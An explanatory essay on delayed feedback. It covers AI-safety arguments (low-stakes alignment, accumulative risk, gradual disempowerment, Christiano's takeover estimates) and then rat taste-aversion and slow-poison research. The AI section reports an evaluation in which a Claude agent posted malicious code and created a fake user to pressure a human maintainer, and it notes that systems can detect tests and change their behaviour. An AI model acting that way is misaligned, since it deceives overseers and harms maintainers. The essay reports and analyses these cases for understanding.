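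The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo questioned whether training AI systems on measurable tasks would lead them to pursue measurable goals. Developers will train a system on tasks with quick feedback until it reasons well, then apply it to slow problems, because they can't train it by letting it run a hospital for twenty years and then scoring it. Ngo saw little reason why a system with a detailed understanding of the world would favour easily measured goals, since people given verbal instructions in an unfamiliar field can learn to pursue subtle aims. He also doubted that organisations fixated on short-term numbers would win, since a firm that cares only about keeping customers this month tends to lose them over the years.

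Christiano agreed that a system might generalise well, and thought some such technique would most likely succeed. His essay was about what happens if none does. He argued that a system trained to do well over 100 days might learn to plan over 10,000 days and still aim for the same kind of score. Generalising from short tasks to long ones doesn't automatically mean generalising from what can be measured to what can't. He regarded this as an open empirical question.

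Ngo's point about firms is strong when customers can tell that a product has failed, but weaker for diffuse harms, because customers who don't know about a harm won't leave because of it.

### Low-stakes decisions

Christiano later defined a simpler version of the alignment problem in *Low stakes alignment* (2021). A situation is low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of an AI system's decisions, so that only its average behaviour over a long time matters. This requires that AI systems can't quickly seize resources or corrupt their own training. Developers keep collecting data and retraining, so if the systems start to behave badly, their behaviour changes before anything irreversible happens.

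In the formal version, ρ (rho) is the most that any one decision can cost, assuming that the system behaves well afterwards. The letter k is the latency of training, meaning the number of decisions the system makes before developers can train it on the results of an earlier one. T is the total number of decisions. The aim is to end up worse off than with a perfectly aligned system by no more than about

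ρ × k × √T

The total loss grows more slowly than the number of decisions, T, so the average loss per decision shrinks as the system keeps running. The guarantee is meaningful only if ρ × k, which Christiano describes as the total damage that AI can do before retraining, is small compared with everything at stake.

Slowly accumulating harm meets the first condition for being low-stakes almost by definition, because each reply or decision does very little damage. It meets the second condition, which is about time, only if correction comes well before the accumulated damage is large or permanent. Suppose an assistant gives a billion replies a day, each of which does at most one cent's worth of harm. If developers can retrain it on the results within a week, ρ × k is $70 million. If nobody can judge the replies for three years, ρ × k is about $11 billion, even though the individual replies are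 no more harmful.

The guarantee also assumes that someone can judge how good each decision was. Christiano acknowledged that the best choice may depend on facts that give no feedback for years, and proposed aiming for decisions that are good given what people could know at the time. Under that standard, a developer can act before the harm appears, but only by foreseeing it.

He also did not think low stakes meant low risk. He wrote that even if safeguards made any big change take thousands of days, things could deteriorate "in a thousand tiny pieces each of which humans cannot understand". A later reviewer of the essay was more optimistic, arguing that existing training methods have more or less solved the low-stakes problem. That may be true of faults that people recognise when they see them, such as the flattery in GPT-4o, which lasted less than a week.

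### Slow accumulation as a route to catastrophe

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive risk, which comes from a single overwhelming event such as an uncontrollable superintelligence taking power, from accumulative risk, which comes from smaller harms that together slowly weaken society. In her main scenario, manipulation, insecure systems, surveillance, loss of trust, economic disruption and violations of rights build up and worsen one another until a shock that a healthier society would have survived causes a collapse.

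Wildavsky's remedy was to recover from errors and learn from them. That is harder to defend if each small harm also reduces society's ability to recover, because its record of surviving earlier shocks then becomes a less and less reliable guide to whether it will survive the next one.

Narayanan and Kapoor agree with Kasirzadeh that the gradual harms deserve more attention. But they object that her scenario relies heavily on hostile actors such as cyberattackers, while they worry about ordinary companies and governments using AI to pursue their interests. They also think the result would be extremely serious but wouldn't threaten humanity's existence. Her scenario shows how a collapse could happen, but not how likely it is.

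*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose influence to AI without any attacker. It starts from the observation that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they need people. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. When AI can do most of this more cheaply, each firm or government has a reason to rely on people less, and people lose some of their bargaining power. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states that live off oil revenue and depend less on taxing their citizens. Losses in one area make losses in others harder to resist. For example, a company that no longer needs workers has more money to spend on lobbying against rules that protect them. Eventually people might be unable to reverse the process, even if no AI system ever tried to seize power.

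A common reply is that people with loyal AI advisers would notice their influence slipping and act to protect it. Kulveit's *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* (2025) complains that people keep shifting the hard part of the problem elsewhere, including to future AI systems. That answers the reply only in part. A loyal adviser can't make a firm hire someone it doesn't need, but it could help voters act while their votes still have some influence. Narayanan and Kapoor, meanwhile, expect many people to move into jobs supervising AI, which would let them keep some of the leverage that Kulveit and colleagues expect them to lose.

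The evidence for *Gradual Disempowerment* is so far mostly economic reasoning and historical comparison. If the paper is right, waiting for an incident would be a poor way to find out, because every step could be legal, profitable and welcome to most of the people involved.

### Christiano's warning of November 2026

Christiano now worries more about a much faster threat, an AI takeover. In November 2026, two months after joining the board of the OpenAI Foundation, he gave three public lectures in Toronto. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that he began by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He meant that AI systems pursuing goals would control what happens on Earth, and that even a president would be as powerless to stop them as an ordinary person is to stop the US military. He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast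 as possible.

Paul Christiano told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the risk for the coming year alone was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly higher if developers took no precautions that slowed them down. In the interview, *Paul Christiano* (2026), he also estimated a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down.

In Scott (2026), *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says*, the board member bases his argument partly on the speed of AI progress. He says AI produced more mathematical advances in October 2026 than the previous decade had, and he thinks AI research could speed up in the same way. AI research is messier than mathematics and needs more computing power, but companies are investing far more in automating it.

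He also doubts that training gives systems the right aims, arguing that it rewards them for high scores, which is different from teaching them to help people (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). His example is a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, in which a Claude agent posted malicious code on the software-sharing site GitHub and, when a human maintainer got in its way, created a fake user to argue on its behalf. More careful testing may not settle the matter because, as he said in a lecture, systems can recognise a test and adjust their behaviour (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*).

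His last worry is that nobody can stop in time, because if a company paused for safety, somebody could steal its models or methods and carry on. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports him saying that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into systems at both OpenAI and Anthropic. He wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they have fixed their security, which might take six to twelve months, and he admits that few people share this view.

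These percentages are one expert's personal judgement, not OpenAI's. A takeover within three years is very different from a slow loss of skill or trust. But the timing problem is similar, because how much a delay matters depends on how soon the damage becomes permanent. If AI went from moderate effects to superhuman ability in a few months, as Christiano thinks possible, a security fix that takes a year would come too late.

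### Where the two sides part

Both sides accept that some errors are unrecoverable. Wildavsky and Weiner (1978), in *The Prophylactic Presidency*, wrote that if the slightest error could spread through a whole system and cause catastrophe, people would need to anticipate the difficulties "from which we could not recover". The two sides disagree about how many of AI's harms are like that. Whether a harm is recoverable can depend on its scale. A doctor whose skills have faded can regain them with practice, but if a whole profession stops training people to work without AI, it may eventually have nobody left who can teach them how.

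The two sides are partly talking about different things when they discuss speed. In the same week as Christiano's lectures, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restated their view, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, that the pace of social change will depend more on people and organisations than on AI's abilities. That limit mostly doesn't apply in Christiano's scenario, because AI could improve AI inside a few companies while hospitals and schools were still deciding what to buy. For slow harms among ordinary users, the relevant speed is how fast people adopt each product, and companies already have those figures.

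The sides also differ over whether early signs exist and whether anyone would act on them. Christiano thinks signs of takeover risk have already appeared. Gibbs (2026), in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*, quotes him as saying that the past few months had brought "roughly the things we might expect to see" shortly before something really bad. A believer in trial and error could reply that the method is working, since evaluators caught the Claude agent. But with a diffuse harm, there may be nothing for an evaluator to catch. The early sign would be a small difference between people who use a product and people who don't, and it gets harder to find as the number of non-users shrinks.

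## Laboratory experiments on how rats learn to avoid poison

How much a delay hinders learning depends partly on the learner, and rats can connect a taste with an illness that starts hours later. If a rat tastes something new and later falls ill, it usually avoids that taste afterwards, often after a single bad experience. Psychologists call this conditioned taste aversion, and it causes bait shyness. Slow poisons do work, but a delay of one hour between the meal and the symptoms, or even six, may be too short to prevent the aversion, although many people believe that any delay is enough.

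### From poisoned bait to saccharin

During the Second World War, British researchers under Charles Elton looked for ways to clear rats and mice from foxholes and beachheads. American Scientist's *Taste, Sickness, and Learning* (2015) recounts that the animals often ate only a little of the poisoned bait, survived and became bait-shy. Julian Rzóska, a member of the team, concluded that the survivors had learned to link their sickness to the food that carried the poison.

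John Garcia came across the same behaviour in the early 1950s while studying radiation at a US Navy laboratory. His rats stopped drinking from the plastic bottles in the radiation chamber but still drank from glass ones. He suspected the plastic gave the water a taste, so he let rats drink saccharin-sweetened water while he irradiated them. They then avoided saccharin for more than a month.

In the mid-1960s, most psychologists thought that an animal could connect two events only if they came within seconds of each other, and usually only after many repetitions. Garcia, Ervin and Koelling challenged this in 1966. They gave rats saccharin to drink, then injected them with apomorphine, a drug that causes nausea, after delays of up to 75 minutes. The rats still learned to avoid saccharin. In *Tilting at the Paper Mills of Academe*, his account of how two journals turned the paper down, Garcia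 reports that delays of up to 30 minutes made little difference to the strength of the aversion. Gradowski's *From fringe to mainstream* quotes an experienced researcher in the field who dismissed Garcia's findings as highly improbable.

Rats can learn from a delayed benefit too. Garcia's group gave sweet water to rats deficient in the vitamin thiamine and injected them with thiamine later. The rats then drank more of the sweet water, and again a 30-minute delay before the injection had little effect.

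The critics' one good point was that some early experiments lacked proper controls. Illness makes a rat wary of any new taste, whether or not it drank anything beforehand, and that wariness could be mistaken for learning. Domjan (2015), in *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect*, describes how he and Van Miller dealt with this. They found that the wariness was gone six hours after the injection that caused the illness. They also ran experiments in which every conditioned rat received both an illness and an electric shock, on different days, and only the order of events varied. Days later, the rats avoided saccharin if illness had followed it but drank it normally if shock had followed it.

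### How long a gap rats can bridge

Smith and Roll (1967) tested the longest delays, in *Trace conditioning with X-rays as an aversive stimulus*. They trained thirsty rats to drink water for 20 minutes a day, then one day replaced the water with a saccharin solution. Different groups received a dose of X-rays 0.5, 1, 2, 3, 6 or 12 hours after they finished drinking. Control rats went through the same routine without the radiation. A day later, each rat could choose between saccharin solution and plain water for 48 hours.

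The irradiated rats avoided saccharin at every delay up to 12 hours, although the 12-hour result was only marginally significant (Spector, 2019, *A Tribute to James C. Smith in Celebration of His 90th Birthday*). When Smith and Roll repeated the experiment with sucrose, the limit was about 6 hours. Nobody is sure why the two sweeteners differed. Spector guesses that saccharin's slight bitterness may make it easier for rats to associate with illness.

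These figures probably understate the gap, because radiation doesn't make a rat feel ill at once. In *Time course of radiation-induced taste aversion conditioning*, Carroll and Smith gave rats saccharin after a similar dose of radiation, and the rats began to drink less of it about 90 minutes after exposure. A rat irradiated 12 hours after drinking may therefore have connected a taste with an illness that started more than 13 hours later.

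The effect does not depend on radiation either. In *Learned taste aversions in rats as a function of delay*, Green and Rachlin made rats sick by spinning them on a turntable, and the rats learned to avoid saccharin they had drunk up to 9 hours earlier.

The ability is narrow, however. Domjan writes that nobody has found learning over gaps of four to six hours in other situations. Rats tolerate much shorter delays even with smell, which is closely related to taste. Garcia's group found that rats learned to avoid an odour if illness followed immediately, but not if it followed 30 minutes later. If the odour came together with a strong taste, rats learned to avoid the odour itself even when the illness came two hours later. How much delay a rat can tolerate therefore depends on which things it has to connect.

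### Why the aversion weakens with delay

Rats learn less as the delay between eating and illness grows. James Kalat and Paul Rozin proposed that a rat treats any new food as possibly dangerous, and learns that the food is harmless as the hours pass without illness. They called this learned safety. On their view, a rat that falls ill a day after a meal fails to blame the food because it has already learned that the food is safe, rather than because it has forgotten the taste, as one might assume.

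Kalat and Rozin (1973), in *"Learned Safety" as a Mechanism in Long-Delay Taste-Aversion Learning in Rats*, first tested how long rats remember a harmless drink. Some rats had drunk a solution once before, some three or seven times, and some never. All then drank it briefly, and half an hour later the experimenters gave them lithium chloride, a salt that makes rats ill. The rats that had drunk the solution before learned a weaker aversion to it. One earlier drink weakened the aversion about as much as three or seven, and a single drink three weeks earlier weakened it about as much as one the day before. Since rats can remember a taste for three weeks, it seems unlikely that they forget the same taste within six hours.

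Their main experiment tested the two explanations against each other. One group drank a new solution half an hour before the poison, another group 4 hours before, and a control group 24 hours before. A fourth group drank it twice, 4 hours before and again half an hour before. If delay weakens the aversion because the memory of the solution fades, the second drink should refresh the memory, and these rats should learn at least as strong an aversion as those that drank only at half an hour. If delay weakens the aversion because the rats learn that the solution is safe, these rats should learn a weaker one, because they have had four hours to learn that.

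| When the rats drank | Aversion expected if memory fades | Aversion expected if rats learn safety | Aversion found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half an hour before | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| 4 hours and half an hour before | At least as strong | Weaker | Weaker |
| 4 hours before | Weaker | Weaker | Weaker |
| 24 hours before | Weakest | Weakest | Weakest |

Kalat and Rozin ran the experiment four times, twice with a protein solution, once with sucrose, and once with salt water, using shorter intervals of 15, 90 and 105 minutes for the salt water. Each time, the rats that drank twice learned significantly less than those that drank only shortly before the poison, and about as little as those that drank only at the longer delay. How much a rat learned depended on the time since it first tasted the solution, even if it had tasted it again more recently.

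This is strong evidence against simple forgetting, and *Taste Aversion Learning Despite Long Delays* (Kwok and Boakes, 2015) gives another argument against it. If rats had unusually durable memories of taste, they should also connect one taste with another that comes much later, but they do so only when the tastes are a few seconds apart. Little evidence supports the idea that the taste lingers in the mouth or stomach until the illness begins. Rats can learn to avoid a drink because of its temperature, even though the drink warms or cools to body temperature soon after they swallow it.

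#### The case for interference

Kwok and Boakes favour Samuel Revusky's 1971 theory that a delay matters only because of what else happens during it. An animal that receives a shock has usually seen and heard many things in the previous minute, and all of them compete to become associated with the shock. But when an animal feels sick, it mainly associates the sickness with something it ate, and it may have tasted nothing else for hours. In Revusky's main experiment, rats drank saccharin, then vinegar 15 minutes later, and received lithium an hour after that. The vinegar weakened their aversion to saccharin, and stronger vinegar weakened it more.

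Kwok and Boakes found that a competing taste interferes most with learning when it comes late in the delay before the illness and when the rat tastes it in the same place as the original drink. Even moving a rat to an unfamiliar cage just before the injection weakened its aversion to sucrose.

It is therefore well established that other tastes interfere, but less clear whether interference explains the whole effect of delay. Kalat and Rozin pointed out that aversions weaken with delay even when rats taste nothing in between, which Revusky's theory does not predict. Kwok and Boakes reply that weak interference may build up from ordinary events, such as eating the usual dry food in the home cage. They were still testing that idea when they wrote, and they acknowledge Domjan's complaint that such explanations usually come after the fact.

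Rats that spend the delay under anaesthetic can learn over longer gaps than usual, which fits both theories. An unconscious rat encounters no competing tastes, and it also has no chance to notice that it feels well.

#### Later challenges to learned safety

Deutsch (1978), in *Effects of CS amount on conditioned taste aversion at different CS-US intervals*, varied how much saccharin the rats drank. At delays of 3 and 9 hours, rats that had drunk 10 ml learned less aversion than rats that had drunk 1 ml. This is hard to explain by fading memory, because a larger drink should leave a stronger memory. It makes sense if more experience with a drink teaches rats that it is safe. But the amount made no difference at 30 minutes, and other researchers had found that a larger drink sometimes produced a stronger aversion. Deutsch concluded that both processes were at work, with fading memory more important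 at short delays and learned safety at long ones. He had only five rats in each group, so the exact pattern is uncertain.

The name "learned safety" may also be too strong, because a rat might learn only that a taste predicts nothing and is not worth attention. Kalat and Rozin raised this possibility themselves, and by 1977 Kalat was writing of "learned noncorrelation". Other researchers preferred "learned familiarity". Under all three accounts, a period without illness after the first taste makes the rat slower to associate that taste with illness later.

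It is also uncertain how long this protection lasts. Kalat and Rozin found it undiminished after three weeks. In Kwok and Boakes's experiment, rats that had drunk a sour solution on two days reacted to it as if it were new after a ten-day wait. However, Kwok and Boakes were measuring something different, namely how much the sour drink interfered with learning about sucrose. *Super-latent inhibition with delayed conditioned taste aversion testing* (2000) reports that rats that had drunk a flavour harmlessly before it was paired with a moderate or severe illness benefited more from that experience 21 days after the illness than 1 day after it. In rats without the harmless experience, the aversion was about as strong on day 21 as on day 1, so they had not simply forgotten being ill.

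### What an uneventful wait can prove

Learned safety is a sensible rule if most poisons act quickly. Suppose one new food in ten is poisonous, and 95% of the animals that eat a poisonous food feel ill within six hours. If a rat still feels well after six hours, the chance that its meal was poisonous falls from 10% to about 0.6%. Now suppose the poison takes days to act, and only 2% of the animals that eat it feel ill within six hours. Feeling well after six hours then lowers the chance only from 10% to 9.8%, but a rat that follows its usual rule will still treat the food as safe.

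Any learner that treats a period without visible harm as proof of safety can make the same mistake. Six months without serious complaints about an AI model would be good evidence against harms that appear within weeks, but almost no evidence against a harm that takes three years to appear.

The mistake also makes rats less responsive to evidence of harm that arrives promptly. In Kalat and Rozin's first experiment, the poison followed the drink by only half an hour, a delay over which rats normally learn easily, but a single harmless drink beforehand still weakened what they learned. If people behave similarly, they might be slow to suspect a familiar assistant that became harmful after an update. Some of that slowness would be reasonable, since a product with a long good record is less likely to be the cause of a new problem, provided that the product has not changed.

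These experiments apply to AI only by analogy, and do not show how users, companies or regulators judge AI systems. People can also work out how long a suspected harm would take to appear and wait until then to draw conclusions, which rats presumably cannot. The experiments are a reason to check whether people do this.

### Which illnesses count, and what gets the blame

Rats can fail to learn to avoid a poison for reasons other than delay. Garcia and Koelling (1966) let rats lick a spout that gave them saccharin and set off a flashing light and a clicking noise. They then made some rats ill and gave others electric shocks. The rats made ill avoided the taste and ignored the light and noise, while the shocked rats did the reverse. Rats evidently connect sickness with what they have tasted, and pain on the skin with what they have seen and heard.

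Nachman and Hartley (1975) compared several rat poisons by pairing them with a taste. Red squill and sodium fluoroacetate produced strong aversions, while warfarin, thallium, cyanide and strychnine produced weak ones or none. Warfarin is an anticoagulant (it stops blood clotting), and drugs of that class can cause some aversion in other conditions. Speed of action alone does not explain the results, because cyanide and strychnine act within minutes. Delay might still explain why rats failed to learn from warfarin and thallium, which both act slowly.

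The kind of symptom must therefore matter too. Strychnine causes convulsions and cyanide stops the body from using oxygen, and a rat may not connect either effect with something it ate. This makes warfarin harder to interpret, because its failure to produce an aversion could come from its delay, from the kind of illness it causes, or from both. Similarly, if users never blame a chatbot for their loneliness, it may be because loneliness takes months to develop, or because loneliness does not seem like something software causes, which a shorter delay would not change.

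Rats can also blame the wrong thing for their illness. In these experiments, X-rays, an injection or a turntable made them ill, but they blamed the taste of the harmless saccharin or sucrose, because it was new and because it was a taste. People also make this mistake. According to American Scientist, Ilene Bernstein and her colleagues gave children an unusual ice cream just before chemotherapy, and the children later ate less of it, although the drugs had made them sick. The researchers then made use of this error by giving children something new to eat at the time of treatment, which made them more likely to turn against that food and less likely to turn against their normal diet.

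A preference for blaming new things would help people notice harm from a new technology, but it would also lead them to blame the technology for harms it had not caused. It would not help them notice slow damage from a familiar product.

### Learning from other rats

Rats can learn about food from each other as well as from their own experience of eating it. They smell each other's breath, and a rat that smells an unfamiliar food together with carbon disulphide, a normal component of rat breath, comes to prefer that food. Learning what to avoid from the breath of a sick companion would seem just as useful.

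Rats do not appear to learn food aversions from one another. *Explaining social learning of food preferences without aversions* (Noble, Todd and Tuci, 2001) reviews experiments by Bennett Galef and his colleagues in which rats smelled a new food on the breath of a poisoned companion and came to prefer it anyway. Galef's group tried again in 1990 and still found no sign that rats pass on aversions. By contrast, a red-winged blackbird will avoid a food after seeing another blackbird react badly to it just once.

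Young rats avoid foods that their elders avoid, but they do so without learning that those foods are poisonous. Galef and Clark (1971) found that pups followed adults to whatever the adults were eating, learned to recognise that food, and then avoided other foods because those were unfamiliar. The pups kept avoiding the alternative diet even after the researchers moved them away from the adults.

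In 1980 Lavin and colleagues let rats drink a flavoured liquid while they shared a cage with a poisoned partner, and the healthy rats learned to avoid the liquid. Bond found a similar "poisoned partner" effect in 1982. These results show that rats can tell when a companion is sick and find it unpleasant. They don't contradict Galef's findings, because the healthy rats learned to avoid something they had drunk themselves. In Galef's experiments, a rat would have had to connect a companion's illness with what the companion had eaten, which rats fail to do.

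#### Why rats might ignore a sick companion

Noble and colleagues used a computer simulation to study why rats might not have evolved this ability. Up to 500 simulated rats lived in 25 nests and searched for food at 50 sites. One food type in ten was toxic, and new types kept appearing. Each rat inherited four traits: how readily it ate new food, whether it smelled its nest-mates' breath, how many of them it smelled, and whether it took their health into account. Rats that ate well and avoided poison had more offspring. The researchers varied the chance that a toxic meal would kill, and ran each version for 25,000 simulated days, or more than 80 generations.

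When toxic food killed at most about 30% of the simulated rats that ate it, the rats evolved to try everything for themselves and ignore each other. When it killed about 40%, they learned both preferences and aversions from their companions' smell. When it killed more than about 55%, they behaved like real rats, in that they hardly ever tried new food, copied each other's preferences, and ignored whether a companion was sick.

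The main reason was that sick rats had become too rare to be worth checking for. In the basic model, a fatal dose killed at once, so as poisons became deadlier, fewer rats came home ill to serve as a warning. When the researchers kept adding sick rats to the nests artificially, the simulated rats went on distinguishing the sick from the healthy however deadly the food was. Checking could also do harm, because a rat that wrongly judged a companion to be sick would give up a good food.

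At Galef's suggestion, Noble and colleagues then added delays to their model. If fatally poisoned rats could return to the nest and show symptoms before they died, other rats benefited from noticing who was sick, even when the food was very deadly. If the symptoms came late and death followed immediately, noticing helped even less than in the basic model, because a doomed rat looked healthy during the delay. A companion that smelled its breath and judged by its health would learn to like the poison.

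This is a problem for the idea that pooling experience protects people from slow harms. Sharing experience works if the people sharing it have had time to be harmed. Before then, they mostly pass on reassurance. If a harm takes three years to appear, a thousand satisfied new users know no more about it than one does.

The simulation shows only that this explanation of rats' behaviour is possible. Noble and colleagues had to guess the energy costs and error rates, and changing those guesses moved the range in which rats paid attention to sickness. They also could not say whether rats that eat a deadly natural toxin usually get back to the burrow before they die. They were more definite about artificial poisons, writing that manufacturers rely on a slow death that gives other rats time to acquire a taste for the bait.

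## Field tests and the design of slow-acting rat poisons

Pest controllers turned to slow poisons after years of trouble with fast ones. In *Bait Shyness to ANTU in Wild Norway Rats*, Gaines and Hayes (1952) measured how rats learn to avoid ANTU, a fast poison introduced during the Second World War. They kept wild rats in barracks-like buildings with plenty of ordinary food. ANTU killed about 68% of the rats that had never encountered it, but only about 15% in buildings where the rats had earlier been offered a weak dose. This effect showed no sign of fading after four months. In a parallel test in cages, rats that ate ANTU a second time died from about as small an amount as rats new to it, which indicates that the experienced rats survived by avoiding the poison rather than by becoming tolerant of it.

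The usual remedy was pre-baiting. Controllers put out harmless food until the rats ate it freely, then added the poison. If bait-shy rats survived, the controllers started again with a different food and poison. This worked, but it took many visits, and local health authorities in Britain often could not keep it up.

Robbins (1980), in *Taste-aversion learning and its implications for rodent control*, found that pre-baiting can hinder animals from learning to avoid a poison, as well as making them less nervous of the bait, which most people had assumed was how it worked. He gave three groups of deer mice plain water, saccharin solution, or saccharin with table salt for eight days. Table salt tastes much like the toxic salt lithium chloride. He then offered all the mice saccharin with lithium chloride. The three groups drank about the same amount for the first 20 minutes, but afterwards the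 mice that already knew the salty-sweet taste drank significantly more than the others, because they were slower to reject the drink once it made them ill. This fits Kalat and Rozin's finding that a harmless first drink weakens a later aversion. House mice showed the same effect, though for them pre-baiting also made the first drink more acceptable.

### The dicoumarol tests

A poison that caused no bait shyness would make pre-baiting unnecessary. Armour and Barnett (1950) tested the anticoagulant dicoumarol for the British agriculture ministry and reported the results in *The Action of Dicoumarol on Laboratory and Wild Rats*. Dicoumarol acts slowly and does little or no harm after a single meal, so they thought rats might not learn to avoid it, in which case controllers could leave it out for months.

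Researchers tested the poison on farms and refuse tips, and estimated rat numbers from how much plain wheat the rats ate each day before and after the poisoning. Two of three early trials failed. In the three main tests on brown rats, the population fell by roughly 69%, 74% and 93% within seven to nine weeks, although the bait was replenished only once a week.

But the rats' consumption of the bait fell faster than their numbers. The clearest case was an isolated refuse tip with probably at least 1,600 rats. Seven weeks of poisoning removed about three quarters of them. Armour and Barnett then put the poison in a different cereal and continued for another 14 weeks, which reduced the remaining population by only about 15%, because births and deaths from the poison were by then roughly equal.

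Taste alone could not explain why the rats ate less and less of the bait over the weeks. When Armour and Barnett gave caged wild rats a choice, nearly all of them ate much more plain wholemeal than wholemeal poisoned with dicoumarol, but the rats disliked the taste from the first day. After a change in the food that carried the poison, the decline in bait-taking paused at one site, and at another the rats ate more for two weeks. That is what one would expect if they had turned against the old food because it had made them ill.

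To test this, Armour and Barnett caught 16 wild rats that had never eaten dicoumarol and offered them plain flour or flour with sugar. Most preferred the sugared flour. The researchers then added dicoumarol to the sugared flour for three or four days, gave the rats only plain flour for six days, and offered the original choice again, without poison. Two rats clearly preferred plain flour. Four more came to prefer it, but only after eating mainly the sugared flour for two to five days, which the researchers could not explain. Seven still favoured the sugared flour, but less than before. The other three developed no lasting aversion to it.

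Armour and Barnett called it "unexpected" that a poison that acts so slowly and unobtrusively caused bait shyness. They thought the shyness probably developed gradually and varied more between rats than the kind that fast poisons cause.

Their evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. The experiment had no comparison group that ate the sugared flour without the poison, so some rats may have grown used to plain flour during the six days when they had nothing else. In the field, the rats most sensitive to dicoumarol may have died first and left hardier ones behind. Sensitivity did vary among laboratory rats. Of those that were not pregnant, some died after 9 days on poisoned food and others after 19. Still, the field results, the change of food and the cage experiment all support the idea that anticoagulants can cause an aversion, as does later research.

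### Warfarin and its successors

By then a better anticoagulant, warfarin, had arrived. It went on general sale in the United States in June 1950. That August, Hayes, the Public Health Service scientist who studied ANTU, described it as the first successful rat poison that animals had to eat several days in a row, and reported that it caused no bait shyness. He called it "self-prebaiting" because a rat gets used to the food during early meals that do it no obvious harm. According to *Anticoagulant resistance in wild Norway rats in New York*, anticoagulants made up an estimated 95% of the American market for rodent poisons by 1969.

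The main laboratory support came in 1959 from Hayes and Gaines, in *Laboratory Studies of Five Anticoagulant Rodenticides*. They gave wild rats and mice a choice between ordinary food and poisoned cornmeal for up to 40 days. Cornmeal's share of the animals' diet was not significantly lower over the whole test than on the first day, which suggests that they were not learning to avoid it. Fast poisons, by contrast, led to almost complete refusal. As the animals sickened, they ate less of both foods. Those that lived longer than two weeks had eaten plenty of poison, so they had not survived by avoiding it. However, Hayes and Gaines had deliberately put the poison in an attractive food, which might have hidden a weak aversion.

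A later study, *Learned Bait-Shyness by Possums (Trichosurus vulpecula)* (Morgan, Milne and O'Connor, 2002), compared poisons that act at very different speeds on brushtail possums, a pest in New Zealand. The researchers gave captive possums doses that most would survive, waited for the survivors to recover, and offered them the same bait again.

| Poison | Time until it takes effect | Survivors that refused the bait |
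|---|---|---|
| Cyanide | 5 minutes | 79% |
| Sodium fluoroacetate | 1 hour | 62% |
| Cholecalciferol | More than 24 hours | 20% |
| Brodifacoum, an anticoagulant | 1 to 4 weeks | 0% |

Delay may not fully explain this pattern, because the poisons also cause different kinds of illness. The zero for brodifacoum comes from only about 13 survivors. Even if a fifth of possums became shy of it, a group that small would contain no shy animals about one time in 18. Morgan and colleagues also waited 34 days before offering brodifacoum again, so they would have missed any aversion that faded as the animals recovered.

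#### Aversions that slow poisons do cause

Cholecalciferol, a form of vitamin D, shows how easily people can overestimate the effect of a delay. Marshall (1984), in *Cholecalciferol*, reported that it caused no bait shyness and that the first rodents died three to four days after treatment. Prescott, El-Amin and Smith (1992), in *Calciferols and bait shyness in the laboratory rat*, pointed out that its effects on the body begin within a day, and found that rats did become bait-shy after recovering from two poisons of this type. The rats developed an aversion to the food used as bait, even when the researchers delivered the poison by stomach tube. Morgan and colleagues describe the aversion as weak, with rats eating less of the bait but not refusing it, and put the delay before the rats felt ill at about 13 hours. That is close to the longest delay over which irradiated rats learned to avoid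 saccharin.

Delay should therefore have been measured to the first symptom rather than to death. A rat can learn from that symptom, which may come days before it dies.

Anticoagulants turned out to have early signs too. In three experiments, Smith and colleagues (1994), in *Symptom-Dependent Taste-Aversion*, gave laboratory rats a non-lethal dose by tube and then offered them two foods. The rats behaved differently within a day of the dose and developed a food aversion, which Smith and colleagues described as "contrary to accepted wisdom". The aversion was strongest when the symptoms were worst, faded as the rats' clotting proteins returned to normal, and ended once they had recovered. Ordinary bait shyness, by contrast, can outlast the illness by months.

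A temporary aversion could explain much of the earlier disagreement. Rats that keep nibbling at a bait for weeks may stay slightly ill and keep avoiding it, as in the dicoumarol field tests, while a researcher who waits for full recovery would find no aversion. But this doesn't explain why four of Armour and Barnett's 16 rats turned against the sugared flour only after eating it without poison for several days.

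*New polymorphisms of Vkork1 gene related to anticoagulant resistance*, a 2025 study of rats and mice in Italy, still gives the usual explanation for the success of anticoagulants, attributing their popularity partly to a late death that prevents rodents from learning to avoid the bait. It would be more accurate to say that they often learn too late. In Cox and Smith (1992), *Rodenticide ecotoxicology*, caged wild rats had access to an anticoagulant for a single day and died five to eleven days after eating it. Two days after the poisoning, six of the ten were bleeding from the nose and paws, although they were still moving about much as before. Learning to avoid the bait from their first symptoms would not have saved them, because they had already eaten a fatal amount.

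#### Rats that never took the bait

On farms, many rats survive anticoagulants without having to learn to avoid them. *Predicting the outcome of rodenticide trials against Norway rats living on farms* (Quy, Cowan and colleagues, 1994) followed 48 treatments in southern England that used two of the later anticoagulants. Only five cleared the farm completely, and in ten there were apparently more rats at the end than at the start. About 90% of the survivors had eaten less than a gram of bait a day.

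Rats are wary of new objects and new foods, and on average the first feeding at a bait point was recorded in the second week. Results were worst on farms with stored grain, where the rats had a familiar supply of food and were seldom disturbed. This wariness protects rats from both fast and slow poisons, because it doesn't depend on any rat having fallen ill, but it also makes them miss good food.

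Pre-baiting helped here too, despite Hayes's description of anticoagulants as self-prebaiting. On farms where the researchers first put out harmless bait for three weeks, rats ate nearly three times as much poisoned bait in the first week of poisoning. After two weeks, about 29% of the rats remained on those farms, compared with about 58% on farms that received the same poison without pre-baiting.

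### Resistance, or correction without learning

Within a decade of warfarin's introduction, some rats could eat it and live. Anticoagulants such as warfarin kill by blocking an enzyme that recycles vitamin K, which the body needs to make clotting proteins. Some rats inherit an altered form of the enzyme that warfarin blocks less well. When pest controllers use warfarin, these rats survive and breed, so resistance becomes more common.

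This is also a kind of feedback, since earlier poisonings change how the population responds to later ones. But no individual rat has to notice that it is ill or connect the illness with a food. The delay before death hardly matters either, because a rat that dies ten days after a meal leaves no more offspring than one that dies within the hour, unless it breeds in between.

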